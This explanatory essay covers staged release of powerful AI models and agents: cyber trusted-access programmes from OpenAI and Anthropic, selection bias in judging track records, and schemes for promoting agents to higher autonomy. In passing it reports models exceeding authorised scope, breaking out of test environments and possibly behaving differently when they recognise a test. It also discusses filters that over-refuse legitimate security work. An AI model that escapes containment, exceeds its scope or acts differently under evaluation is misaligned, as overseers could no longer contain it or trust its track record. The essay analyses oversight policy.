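# Staged expansion of AI autonomy: trusted-access periods and selection bias

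## Staged access, track records and selection bias

Staged access means releasing a powerful AI model in steps. The developer starts with a few chosen users, or gives an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own, with tools such as a web browser) little freedom, and widens the permission if this goes well. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of release methods, describes the time between stages as time to watch for malicious users and study possible harms. An early case was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, says the company also used findings from the smaller versions to decide what to do with the larger ones. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each gave strong new models to restricted groups first, and in September Google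 did the same with Gemini 4 Argon, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

Every such scheme requires a decision about whether to expand. Suppose that fifty organisations have used a new model for three months and nobody has reported serious harm. The developer must now choose whether to admit a few hundred more, let the model act with fewer human approvals, or wait. The lack of reported harm seems to be a reason to go ahead, but its strength depends partly on how the developer picked the fifty and whether the next stage will be similar to this one.

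### Access for people, autonomy for the system

A staged scheme can widen access, which is what a person or organisation may do with a model, and autonomy, which is what the system may do without a human approving it first.

Anthropic's programme for defenders of important software is an example of widening access. *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how the company gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, to launch partners such as Apple, Cisco and the Linux Foundation, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Two months later, Anthropic announced that it would give about 150 more organisations access to the same model. A record from those two months bears on whether organisations of this kind misuse such a tool or let it reach people who would.

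OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) offers an example of staged autonomy with three stages: research inside sealed computing environments, practical use by OpenAI's employees, and release to outsiders, with a safety review before each move. The users in the first two stages are all OpenAI staff, but the model's reach grows between them. The relevant track record is therefore the model's conduct, which can be poor even when its users are honest. Stricter customer vetting would not have fixed the problem that led OpenAI to hold back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, which was that it fell short on "staying within scope and authorization" (OpenAI, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

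*How Does Access Impact Risk?*, from a working group at the think tank IST, concluded that wider access raises both the risk of malicious use and the risk that someone takes the human out of the loop. It drew on expert meetings, interviews and a survey, so its conclusion is an informed judgement that these risks rise, without a measured rate. Still, it is easy to see why the second risk would rise, since among many more customers a few will turn off human approvals.

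A stage is a period in which permissions stay fixed, and a gate is the rule or decision that moves a user or system to the next stage or back to an earlier one. In *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024) asked leading companies to publish their criteria for rolling access forward, rolling it back and refusing release. In practice, the criteria can be looser. OpenAI said in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) that it expected its scheme to evolve with what it learned from early participants, but that statement sets no threshold.

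A track record is the count of a stage's outcomes together with the exposure, meaning the number of uses, tasks or hours in which something could have gone wrong. Exposure is easy to overstate, and it depends on the risk being assessed, so the same quarter can provide a fair amount of evidence about the system but very little about its customers. Suppose the fifty organisations ran 40,000 tasks (the figures are invented), and in 2,000 of them the model had the means to alter a live computer system. The exposure for whether the model damages systems when unsupervised is 2,000 at most, and less if a human approved some of the changes. The exposure for whether customers use the model for crime is closer to fifty, because an organisation with no criminal intent one day will usually have none the next, and its thousandth task adds little to what its first hundred showed.

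The target population is the set of users, systems and tasks to which the next stage would extend the permission. It can be very similar to the population in the record or very different from it. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, it began with select customers of one access tier and planned to add all approved customers of that tier within weeks, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*. This was a small change in population. The expansion in Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) was a larger one, since the 150 new organisations brought in industries such as power, water and healthcare that the original partners had barely covered. According to the same announcement, hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will likely need such capabilities. A record that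 is decent evidence about the next 150 vetted companies may be very poor evidence about this much larger group.

### The lender's mistake

Selection bias is the error of drawing a conclusion about a whole group from members who were not chosen at random. For example, a lender can see whether people repay only if it approved their loans, a situation statisticians call selective labels.

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications, approves the 600 that look soundest and rejects the other 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 18 default, which is 3 per cent. Had the lender approved the other 400 too, 80 of them would have defaulted, and the rate among all applicants would have been 98 in 1,000, or nearly 10 per cent. The lender never sees those 80 defaults because it never made the loans. If it assumes that the 3 per cent rate applies to all applicants and relaxes its standards as a result, the newly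 approved borrowers will default at 20 per cent.

The 3 per cent default rate is correct for the 600 borrowers, and a lender offering those same people a second loan on similar terms could reasonably start from it. The mistake is applying it to people the lender turned away. The better the lender is at spotting bad risks, the wider the gap in default rates between its borrowers and everyone else. If it had chosen 600 applicants at random, it would have seen about 59 defaults and had a roughly accurate rate for all applicants.

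Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, studied this problem in credit scoring, where a lender uses a statistical model to predict who will default. They explain that testing such a model only on accepted clients makes it look better than it is, because an earlier model rated those clients' applications the least risky. They could check their methods against a set of loans that a real lender had approved at random, which most lenders don't have. Predicting how rejected applicants would have behaved was hard and brought only modest gains. Correcting the evaluation was more promising. Their results suggest that a lender could make about eight per cent more profit by using the corrected figures to decide what share of applicants to accept, which is similar to deciding how far to widen access to an AI system. The eight per cent figure should not be applied to AI,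 though, because the serious harms that worry developers are rarer and harder to count than loan defaults.

When a developer gives access only to organisations with good security and a defensive purpose, its clean record partly reflects the model, partly the safeguards, and partly the developer's skill in choosing those organisations.

### The argument from a good record

In other industries that deal in dangerous technology, companies write safety cases, which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI treats them as an aspiration for AI, given how much can change with each new level of capability. The form is useful all the same, because it makes a developer write down what it is assuming. Written out like this, the step from a quiet trusted-access period to a wider permission rests on five premises:

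1. The record counts what really happened.
2. The exposure is large enough for the harm in question.
3. Those in the record resemble those who come next.
4. The tasks and the supervision stay alike.
5. Conduct does not depend on being on trial.

If all five hold, the next stage should produce serious harm at about the rate in the record, within a margin of error determined by the amount of exposure. Whether that rate is tolerable is a separate judgement, on which the record has no bearing.

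A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Call the rate of harm that the developer wrote down the recorded rate, and the rate that really occurred the actual rate. The underlying rate is what the trusted period would have produced had it run on for years under the same conditions. The next rate is the one that the wider permission will bring. Then

next rate − recorded rate = (next rate − underlying rate) + (underlying rate − actual rate) + (actual rate − recorded rate).

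This is true by construction because the middle terms cancel. Suppose the developer recorded no harm in the 2,000 tasks but missed one incident, so the actual rate was 0.05 per cent. Suppose also that the underlying rate was 0.1 per cent, meaning the developer was slightly lucky, and that the rate in the next stage is 0.5 per cent because the newcomers are less careful. The total error is 0.5 percentage points, of which 0.05 comes from bad counting, 0.05 from luck and 0.4 from the difference between the stages. Ten times as many tasks would shrink the part due to luck but leave the other two roughly unchanged. A much longer record is therefore a weaker answer to concerns about selection bias than it may seem.

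A complete count of outcomes depends on what the developer can observe and what people are willing to report. OpenAI's more permissive security models may come with limits on uses it cannot observe, such as those where it keeps no data, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026). On third-party platforms, the company has a less direct view of the user and the purpose of a request. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large general-purpose models, noted that outside auditors might fear losing early access if they shared unflattering results. Successes also go uncounted. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified software flaws between April and July 2026, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because the data came from a survey of a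 limited number of partners, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Mishaps are less pleasant to report than successes, so a developer should not assume that a similar survey would find them all.

How much exposure is enough depends on how rare the feared harm is. Three months is not an established standard. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* found no standard length for a stage and estimated that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks, months or sometimes years.

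Assuming that later users will resemble early ones repeats the lender's mistake. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* acknowledged that a staged release may not reveal every use, and proposed that a neutral third party choose the early users. That would widen the range of uses in the record, but the early group still would not be a random sample, because a conscientious third party would reject the applicants who looked most dangerous.

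Tasks and supervision can change even when the users stay the same. OpenAI says that it relies heavily on sealed environments and monitoring during training, and that the model's own alignment (its disposition to act as its developers intend) matters more as access grows. A period without incidents in a sealed environment may therefore reflect the containment rather than the model's alignment. A partner that hopes for broader permissions also has good reason to be careful until it gets them, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it.

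Each premise can fail while the others hold, so the following sections examine them one at a time. If a premise fails, the developer needs another reason to think the next stage is safe, but the failure does not show that the stage is dangerous.

### Limiting harm and gaining time

A staged scheme can limit harm as well as gather evidence. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small, selected group partly because the developer can then update or shut down every copy of the system with little disruption, and because any harm from an undetected fault stays smaller. If one organisation in a thousand would do grave damage with a model, a developer should expect 0.05 such cases after admitting fifty organisations, compared with a hundred after admitting 100,000. Admitting fifty is safer even if the developer learns nothing from them.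 Containment can fail, however, if the model leaks. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on hosted computers, but the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, leaked 12 days later.

Developers often give uncertainty as their reason for expanding access slowly. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that when OpenAI restricted its Sol model in June 2026, at the US government's request, it cited unforeseen risks, especially if users combined the model with other tools. Such uncertainty justifies keeping the group of users small, but a small group may not resolve it.

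Another aim of staged access is to give defenders a head start. Anthropic expected in June 2026 that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months, and wanted important software repaired before then. Success here is measured by the number of flaws fixed, and how well the program has done is disputed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, counted 5,276 confirmed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger by early November and only 217 fixes. Anthropic has blamed a shortage of people to check the findings, and the ledger may well not include repairs that partners made in their own closed code. Even if the head start succeeded, that would not be evidence that the next thousand applicants can be trusted with the model.

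The aims of limiting harm and learning how other users would behave can also conflict. To limit harm, a developer should admit the safest applicants it can find, but it learns the least about everyone else from their good behaviour. In June, Anthropic made general release conditional on safeguards strong enough to stop misuse by strangers, rather than on its partners' conduct, and said that to its knowledge no developer had yet built such safeguards.

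## Who is admitted first to a restricted AI model

A developer that restricts a new model can find its first users by taking applications and checking who the applicants are, or by picking organisations and approaching them. In June 2026, OpenAI previewed a model with about 20 partners whom the US government had approved. The selection method determines whose conduct enters the track record, and the developer can see only as much of that conduct as the terms of admission allow.

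Trusted-access programmes give a strong model to people the developer has checked, whereas OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019 by giving the public weaker versions first. Anyone could download the smallest version in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a network learns from its training text), in November. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions with a few research groups, who studied questions such as whether extremists could use the model and whether software could detect its text. It also watched public forums and reported finding people discussing misuse but no direct misuse. Nobody had vetted the people downloading GPT-2, so the record covered a wide public, although for most of the year that public had only the weaker versions.

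### Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, alongside a programming model called GPT-5.3-Codex. It wanted a better way to handle ambiguous requests. Someone who asks a model to find the weak points in a program may own it and want to repair it, or may want to break into it. The wording can be the same in both cases, so refusing hampers the owner but answering may help an attacker. OpenAI therefore decided to consider who was making the request as well as what it said.

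OpenAI gave ordinary users a model trained to refuse plainly malicious requests, and automated classifiers flagged suspicious activity. For riskier security work, OpenAI set up a check based on identity and trust. Teams that wanted a still more permissive model could express interest in an invite-only programme. Even these teams had to obey rules against stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission.

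In April, about two months after the pilot began, OpenAI widened it to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that protect critical software, according to TestingCatalog. It added higher tiers for people who completed stronger authentication, and a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refused fewer security requests and could analyse compiled programs for malware without their source code. VPNCentral's *OpenAI expands cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber access for trusted organizations* adds that OpenAI kept stricter controls on the more permissive capabilities.

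The next model's versions were divided more clearly by task. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) described GPT-5.5-Cyber, which defenders could use to write working demonstrations of the flaws they found, and a milder version of GPT-5.5, which helped other members read unfamiliar code or review repairs. By June, members who wanted to do penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses) needed GPT-5.5-Cyber and stronger verification. Approval for the milder version did not automatically include access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

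Applicants had to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they planned. OpenAI then weighed their identity, the risks, the intended use and their ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. The last factor has little to do with honesty. A student with a clean record and a modest project could lose a place to a large security company simply because the company would be more useful, so the applicants OpenAI admitted probably differ from the rest in more than trustworthiness.

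Two conditions affect what OpenAI can learn from its members. Approval does not include zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps no copy of a customer's requests. Customers who want that must arrange it separately. Members also may not resell their access, build it into a product or let outsiders use it. Otherwise, an approved company could open the model to any number of people OpenAI had never checked.

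OpenAI has since made an exception to the ban on outside use. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported in June that a new partner programme would let vetted security companies use the models to protect their customers' systems. OpenAI says approved partners can put the models into security products and managed services. The programme benefits many organisations that would never apply themselves, but OpenAI must rely partly on its partners' judgement about whom to serve.

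### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

In August, OpenAI reorganised trusted access into two tiers under Daybreak, its wider set of security tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were getting high rates of refusal from the leading models at the time. Daybreak Blue, which OpenAI recommends to most defenders, switches off the filters that screen security requests before they reach a general model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, though the model itself can still refuse. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work, including the new GPT-5.6-Cyber.

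Daybreak Red expands what members can do with advanced cyber requests far more than Daybreak Blue does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of such requests, which included bypassing a login and chaining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them in ordinary use and 2.0 per cent with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the model available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent. A year without incidents among Blue members would therefore be weak evidence about how the same people would use Red, since the model would have refused most of their worst requests.

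OpenAI controlled access with identity checks, account security, monitoring, limits on approved uses and legal declarations. From 1 September it also required individual members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that makes a stolen password much less useful. Checking applicants does little good if someone else can get into their accounts. OpenAI acknowledged that models with reduced safeguards carry a risk of misalignment as well as misuse, and urged members to turn on automatic review of an agent's riskier actions.

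By late November 2026 the rules had tightened in some respects. In August OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals and organisations, but individuals can now apply only for Blue, though a few have Red as an exception. Blue's benefits have also shrunk. It still reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, but members need Red for fewer refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra. The strongest security model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires Red, a separate approval and a security set-up that OpenAI has verified. Buying a contract does not guarantee admission to either tier or to GPT-6 Cyber.

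OpenAI thus seems to approve people for a particular model, which is sensible when each new model can do more damage than the last. So a member's good record with one model does not automatically carry over to the next.

Customers who have both GPT-6 Cyber and zero data retention must set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which relays reports from CyberScoop and TechCrunch, mentions extra monitoring for rule-breaking and says the model checks in with OpenAI more often when a request involves high-risk behaviour. Some of these measures concern the model's conduct more than the customer's. OpenAI's models had broken out of test environments over the summer, and OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* stresses that the company trained the new model to stay within the scope that researchers set.

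OpenAI has said that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak. The results it published in August were benchmark scores, a customer's praise, and a list of flaws that the company had found with GPT-5.6-Cyber, including more than 400 in the core of one popular operating system. The announcement did not say how many accounts had been suspended or how many suspicious requests had turned out to be attacks. OpenAI must have some of this information if its monitoring works at all, and outsiders would learn more about the members from it than from a count of repaired bugs.

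### Project Glasswing

Anthropic itself chose the first partners of Project Glasswing. In April 2026 there were about 50, which built or maintained software that many others depend on. In June, after talks with its partners, the security industry and the US government, Anthropic added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries. Each had to meet its security requirements before receiving the model. Anthropic said at the time that a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

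The admission criteria mainly test an applicant's importance. They suit a programme meant to repair the most critical software before attackers get similar tools, and the security requirements make stolen access less likely. They are much less useful for choosing people whose behaviour will inform a later release, because companies that guard the data of 100 million people have security departments and lawyers that few later users will have.

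The first results came on 22 May. Partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month, and most had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's traffic infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff considered the model's false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

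Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and for these it published enough data to follow the findings from discovery to repair. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed 1,587 (90.6 per cent) as real flaws and 1,094 as serious. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers and that they had patched 75. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

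The later figure of 129,000 flaws is based on weaker information. It comes from 33 reports by partners who classified their findings differently, and fewer than half of them said how many flaws they had patched, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). When Anthropic started a further programme for infrastructure and open-source software on 8 October, it said that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

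All of these numbers measure benefit. Neither the May results nor the June announcement gives a misuse rate, which would require a count of the users or requests that broke the rules, the number that Anthropic had checked, and an estimate of how many violations its checks would miss. If a partner's employee found ten flaws, reported them all, and sold one to a criminal before it was fixed, the tally of flaws would rise by ten, the same as if the employee had sold none.

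On 2 June, Anthropic still lacked the safeguards it had required for general release. About a week later it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards, as South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reported. Anthropic may have been able to move this quickly partly because the safeguards did not have to distinguish honest users from dishonest ones, and it could therefore admit the public without first learning whether they were trustworthy. In October, it described the safeguards on its generally available models, which by then included Fable 5.1, as conservative enough to block most security work of any kind.

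### Mythos 5 and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for narrower groups. In August it let companies on its Enterprise plans use the model inside Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests repairs. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, Anthropic also promised direct access later through its Cyber Verification Program, which already gave vetted defenders fewer restrictions on weaker models. Claude Security let many more people benefit from Mythos 5 but confined them to one fairly safe task, so good behaviour there would reveal little about what those customers would do with direct access to the model.

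On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program. Applicants now choose among three tiers, which Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and analysing malware. Security teams can apply, and so can open-source maintainers and individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
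- Red Team Access adds penetration testing and simulated attacks on systems that the applicant has permission to test. Individual researchers cannot apply, and a review may take a few weeks.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and serves a small number of organisations that test such things as power grids, flight systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews each of them together with the US government.

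Glasswing's members move into Specialized Access and need no new approval for the models they already use. The programme has kept adding models since October, and Anthropic's current help page for it lists Mythos 5.2.

Anthropic published a test comparing the access tiers, in which Claude Opus 5.5 attempted ten simulated multi-stage attacks five times each. Without programme access, the model's safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, about the same share as with no safeguards. Anthropic said the results made it confident that it could share such capabilities safely with more defenders.

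The test supports that conclusion for the lowest tier, where the blocks still prevent much of the misuse. For Red Team Access, it shows that much depends on choosing the right organisations. Anthropic still blocks the most destructive actions there, such as deploying ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays), but the blocks would do little to stop a dishonest member from using ordinary attack techniques. The remaining protection comes from reviewing organisations before admission and monitoring them afterwards.

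Anthropic requires members of the programme to let it retain data so that it can look for misuse, but organisations that already have its permission to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 with zero data retention can keep that arrangement. A substitute, which will store the data on the customer's own cloud systems under safeguards, was due later in the autumn. Until it arrives, Anthropic may know least about some of its most trusted customers, and a lack of recorded misuse among them would be weak evidence that there was none.

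### The Sol preview and the rollout of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was far smaller than either company's main programme. It had about 20 partners, whom the US government approved, and lasted less than six weeks, ending when OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July. That may well have been long enough for a government review or for partners to find technical faults. But the partners' good conduct could hardly have justified extending access from about 20 selected organisations to anyone with an account. As with Fable 5, the public version relied on filters, which OpenAI admits can also block legitimate defensive work.

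OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more gradually. It delayed the model in August after safety tests found that it had reached what the company classes as critical hacking ability. On 3 September it began giving the model to a limited set of organisations, and said that paying ChatGPT users would get it over the following days. Because this schedule was set in advance, wider access did not depend on what the first users did, though OpenAI could still have stopped the rollout if something had gone badly wrong. Most people who use Astra today have the standard safeguards, and customers generally need Daybreak Red to get fewer refusals on security work.

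The table compares the programmes on the points that matter most for a later decision.

| Programme | Who was eligible | Who decided | What the developer monitored | Published results | Criterion for widening, stated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Anyone for the smaller versions, a few research groups for the larger | OpenAI | Public forums, partners' research | Talk of misuse, no direct misuse found | No numerical threshold |
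| Trusted Access for Cyber, now Daybreak | Verified individuals and organisations; Red now takes applications only from organisations | OpenAI | Requests and accounts, with data retained by default | Flaws found, test scores, customers' comments | None |
| Project Glasswing | About 50 organisations with critical software, then about 150 more | Anthropic, after talks with the US government about the expansion | Security requirements at entry; later monitoring unclear | Flaws found, confirmed and patched | None for adding partners; strong safeguards for general release |
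| Mythos 5 and the Cyber Verification Program | Enterprise customers for code scanning; vetted defenders for wider use | Anthropic, with the US government for the top tier | Retained data, with some exceptions | Flaws found, share of attacks blocked in each tier | None identified |
| GPT-5.6 Sol preview | About 20 partners | OpenAI, with US government approval | Unclear | None identified | None identified |
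| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations, then paying users | OpenAI | Use under standard safeguards | None identified for the first group | A timetable |

GPT-2 is the only entry with a published finding about misuse, and that finding was weak because people who misuse a model seldom announce it on a public forum.

### The dispute over fair selection

Critics complain that outsiders cannot check developers' claims about these programmes. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier accepted that the project was finding many flaws, some dangerous, but objected that almost none had been repaired and that Anthropic would not release the details. He called its "trust us" attitude a big problem. VulnCheck's researcher counted few fixes in Anthropic's public ledger, and VulnCheck also found inconsistencies within it. For example, one list contained 70 entries from the standard catalogue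 of software flaws, while the main ledger contained 82. Neither figure matched the 421 repairs that Anthropic claimed.

The errors are a reason for caution. A company has every incentive to count its successes properly, so if outsiders find mistakes in a public list of them, they have no reason to assume that an unpublished list of violations is more accurate. Careless bookkeeping is a likely explanation, however, and VulnCheck thought the tools extremely valuable. The errors also concern repairs, which are not direct evidence of the partners' honesty.

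The names of the participants are often secret as well. A few Indian organisations joined Glasswing in June, but nobody disclosed which ones, according to Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model*. A power company may have good reasons to keep quiet about the flaws it is looking for. But without at least a breakdown by size, industry and country, outsiders cannot tell how closely the members resemble those who might be admitted next. Anthropic could publish such a breakdown without naming anyone.

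The other complaint is that selection favours large firms. Glasswing favoured them almost by definition, since few small companies write software whose failure would affect 100 million people. The later programmes admit smaller applicants. However, both companies exclude individuals from the tiers meant for penetration testing, even though independent researchers find many of the flaws that companies later repair. Some researchers told TechCrunch that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can download an open-weight model and remove its guardrails.

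Verification restrains only those who ask for permission, which is a serious limitation because attackers can use downloadable models instead. If those models lag far behind the restricted ones, the restrictions still deny attackers something valuable, but if the gap is narrow, the restrictions mostly inconvenience defenders.

The developers reply that tools with both good and bad uses need verified users. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the ability that helps a security team find and repair a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's general models therefore block most such work, and the company lifts the blocks for people it has vetted. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* concedes that asking for identification and professional details will not prevent all misuse, but says that these checks reduce the risk in combination with other safeguards.

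OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to help those with less money. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites infrastructure operators, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access, and Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security. Anthropic now offers open-source projects free scans by its strongest models. A maintainer who mainly wants to find flaws gets much of the benefit from a scan, and Anthropic does not have to decide whether to trust that person with the model.

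The reply is partly convincing. If a request looks the same whoever sends it, the developer needs to know something about the sender. This justifies checking an applicant's identity and permission to test a system, but it does not explain why a researcher who passes both checks, and has reported flaws responsibly for years, should be ineligible for a tier that a small testing firm can enter. There may be practical reasons, since an organisation can appoint an administrator to control which employees use the tool, and can prove it has security controls that one person working from home would struggle to match. But subsidies do not help people who are ineligible, and the developers would answer the complaint better by publishing their reasons for excluding people and the number of applicants they turn down on each ground.

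Excluding independent researchers from the most permissive tiers also means developers have no record of how these researchers would behave there, so they cannot tell whether the exclusion was right. Lenders have the same problem with applicants they reject. A developer could find out by admitting some of these researchers under close supervision, perhaps choosing them by lottery from those who pass the identity checks.

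## How an AI agent is moved to a higher level of autonomy

A company might first let a coding agent only suggest changes to its software, then let it make changes with an engineer's approval, and eventually without anyone checking first. The obvious evidence for each step is how the agent performed under closer supervision.

### Ability and permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) distinguishes five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. It illustrates them with the example of a user who asks an agent to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy.

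| Level | User's role | How the work gets done |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests searches or summarises pages |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, and asks the user for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action |
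| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or switch it off |

The agent has the same model and tools at every level, so the developer chooses the level. A very capable agent can work at level 1, and a weak one can work at level 5 if its task is simple and harmless.

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate from an outside body stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate in a given environment. The developer would have to renew it after changing the agent or its environment, for example by giving the agent a tool that can edit a database. Testers would find an agent's level by letting it attempt a set of tasks alone, then gradually adding human help until it reached a pass mark. This measures how much help the agent needs, which may differ from how much supervision it should have. For example, an agent could pass every task alone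 and still delete something important along the way.

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) rate an AI system's capability separately from its permission to act. At ExxonMobil, where they work, reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 to C5, and then decide what it may do, from A1 to A5. At A2 the agent only gives advice, at A3 it acts under supervision, and at A4 it pursues a goal without anyone watching each step. The capability rating sets the highest permission level that reviewers can consider. If they find the risk too high at that level, they consider a lower one, and a system that is too risky even at A1 needs a redesign.

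The company holds two of its systems one level below their ability. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. It can plan and complete the whole job (C4), but it runs under supervision (A3) because a badly chosen repair could corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It could carry out tasks itself (C3), but the company lets it only advise (A2) because installing the wrong equipment down a well is irreversible and the system's answers are hard to check against an independent source.

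Zheng and colleagues say that an organisation can raise or lower a system's permission without reassessing its ability. For the data system, they mention better ways to undo mistakes and growing confidence in its operation as reasons to move up. Being able to undo mistakes more easily is a good reason even without a longer track record, because each mistake then does less harm. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, likewise call for stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, than on drafting an email. Growing confidence is a vaguer reason, and Zheng and colleagues don't say how to test whether there is enough.

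### The Digital Apprentice rule

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes an agent that learns how a particular professional works and earns autonomy separately for each skill. The agent begins by watching, and once a human authorises it, it enters a sandbox tier, where it writes drafts in isolation and a human reviews all of them. In the next tier, its drafts are meant for real use, but a human must approve each one before it has any outside effect. In the top tier, it acts alone under automatic monitoring, and the human steps in only for exceptions.

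To decide on promotions after the sandbox, Weber and Taneja divide the agent's outputs into windows of equal size that do not overlap. For each window they calculate

correction rate = outputs that a human corrected ÷ all outputs in the window.

The agent moves up a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- Its correction rate is no higher than a fixed ceiling.
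- A large enough share of its outputs reach a minimum quality score. This condition applies only if the organisation has a validated way of scoring them.
- A human explicitly authorises the promotion.

The system automatically moves a skill down a tier when its correction rate exceeds a separate limit, or when the work becomes too unlike what the agent has handled before. To regain the tier, the agent must meet every condition again and get a new authorisation. It makes sense for demotion to be easier than promotion, because wasting some of a reviewer's time on an unnecessary demotion is less serious than the harm an unnecessary promotion can allow.

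Suppose two agents draft replies to insurance claims, and a human approves each reply. The company uses windows of 50 replies and a ceiling of 5 per cent, and wants at least 90 per cent of replies to score 0.8 or more. These thresholds and the results below are invented.

| | Corrections three windows ago | Two windows ago | One window ago | Current window | Current replies scoring 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
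| Agent A | 9 (18%) | 6 (12%) | 4 (8%) | 2 (4%) | 47 (94%) |
| Agent B | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) | 0 (0%) | 1 (2%) | 49 (98%) |

Agent A meets the conditions on corrections and quality, so a manager may promote it. Agent B fails because its current correction rate of 2 per cent is no lower than its rate three windows ago. Yet reviewers corrected B only three times in 200 replies, compared with 21 times for A. If B had needed no corrections three windows ago, it could not have passed now, since its rate cannot fall below zero. Requiring improvement is reasonable for an agent that starts out making many mistakes, but a company using this rule would need an exception for one that is good from the start.

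The rule can also promote an agent by luck. Suppose an agent never improves and each of its replies has an 8 per cent chance of needing a correction. With windows of 50 replies, it would meet both conditions on corrections about 19 per cent of the time, and would have a 46 per cent chance of meeting them at least once in three consecutive checks. A low quality score or the manager might still prevent the promotion, and larger windows would make it less likely that the agent met the conditions by luck.

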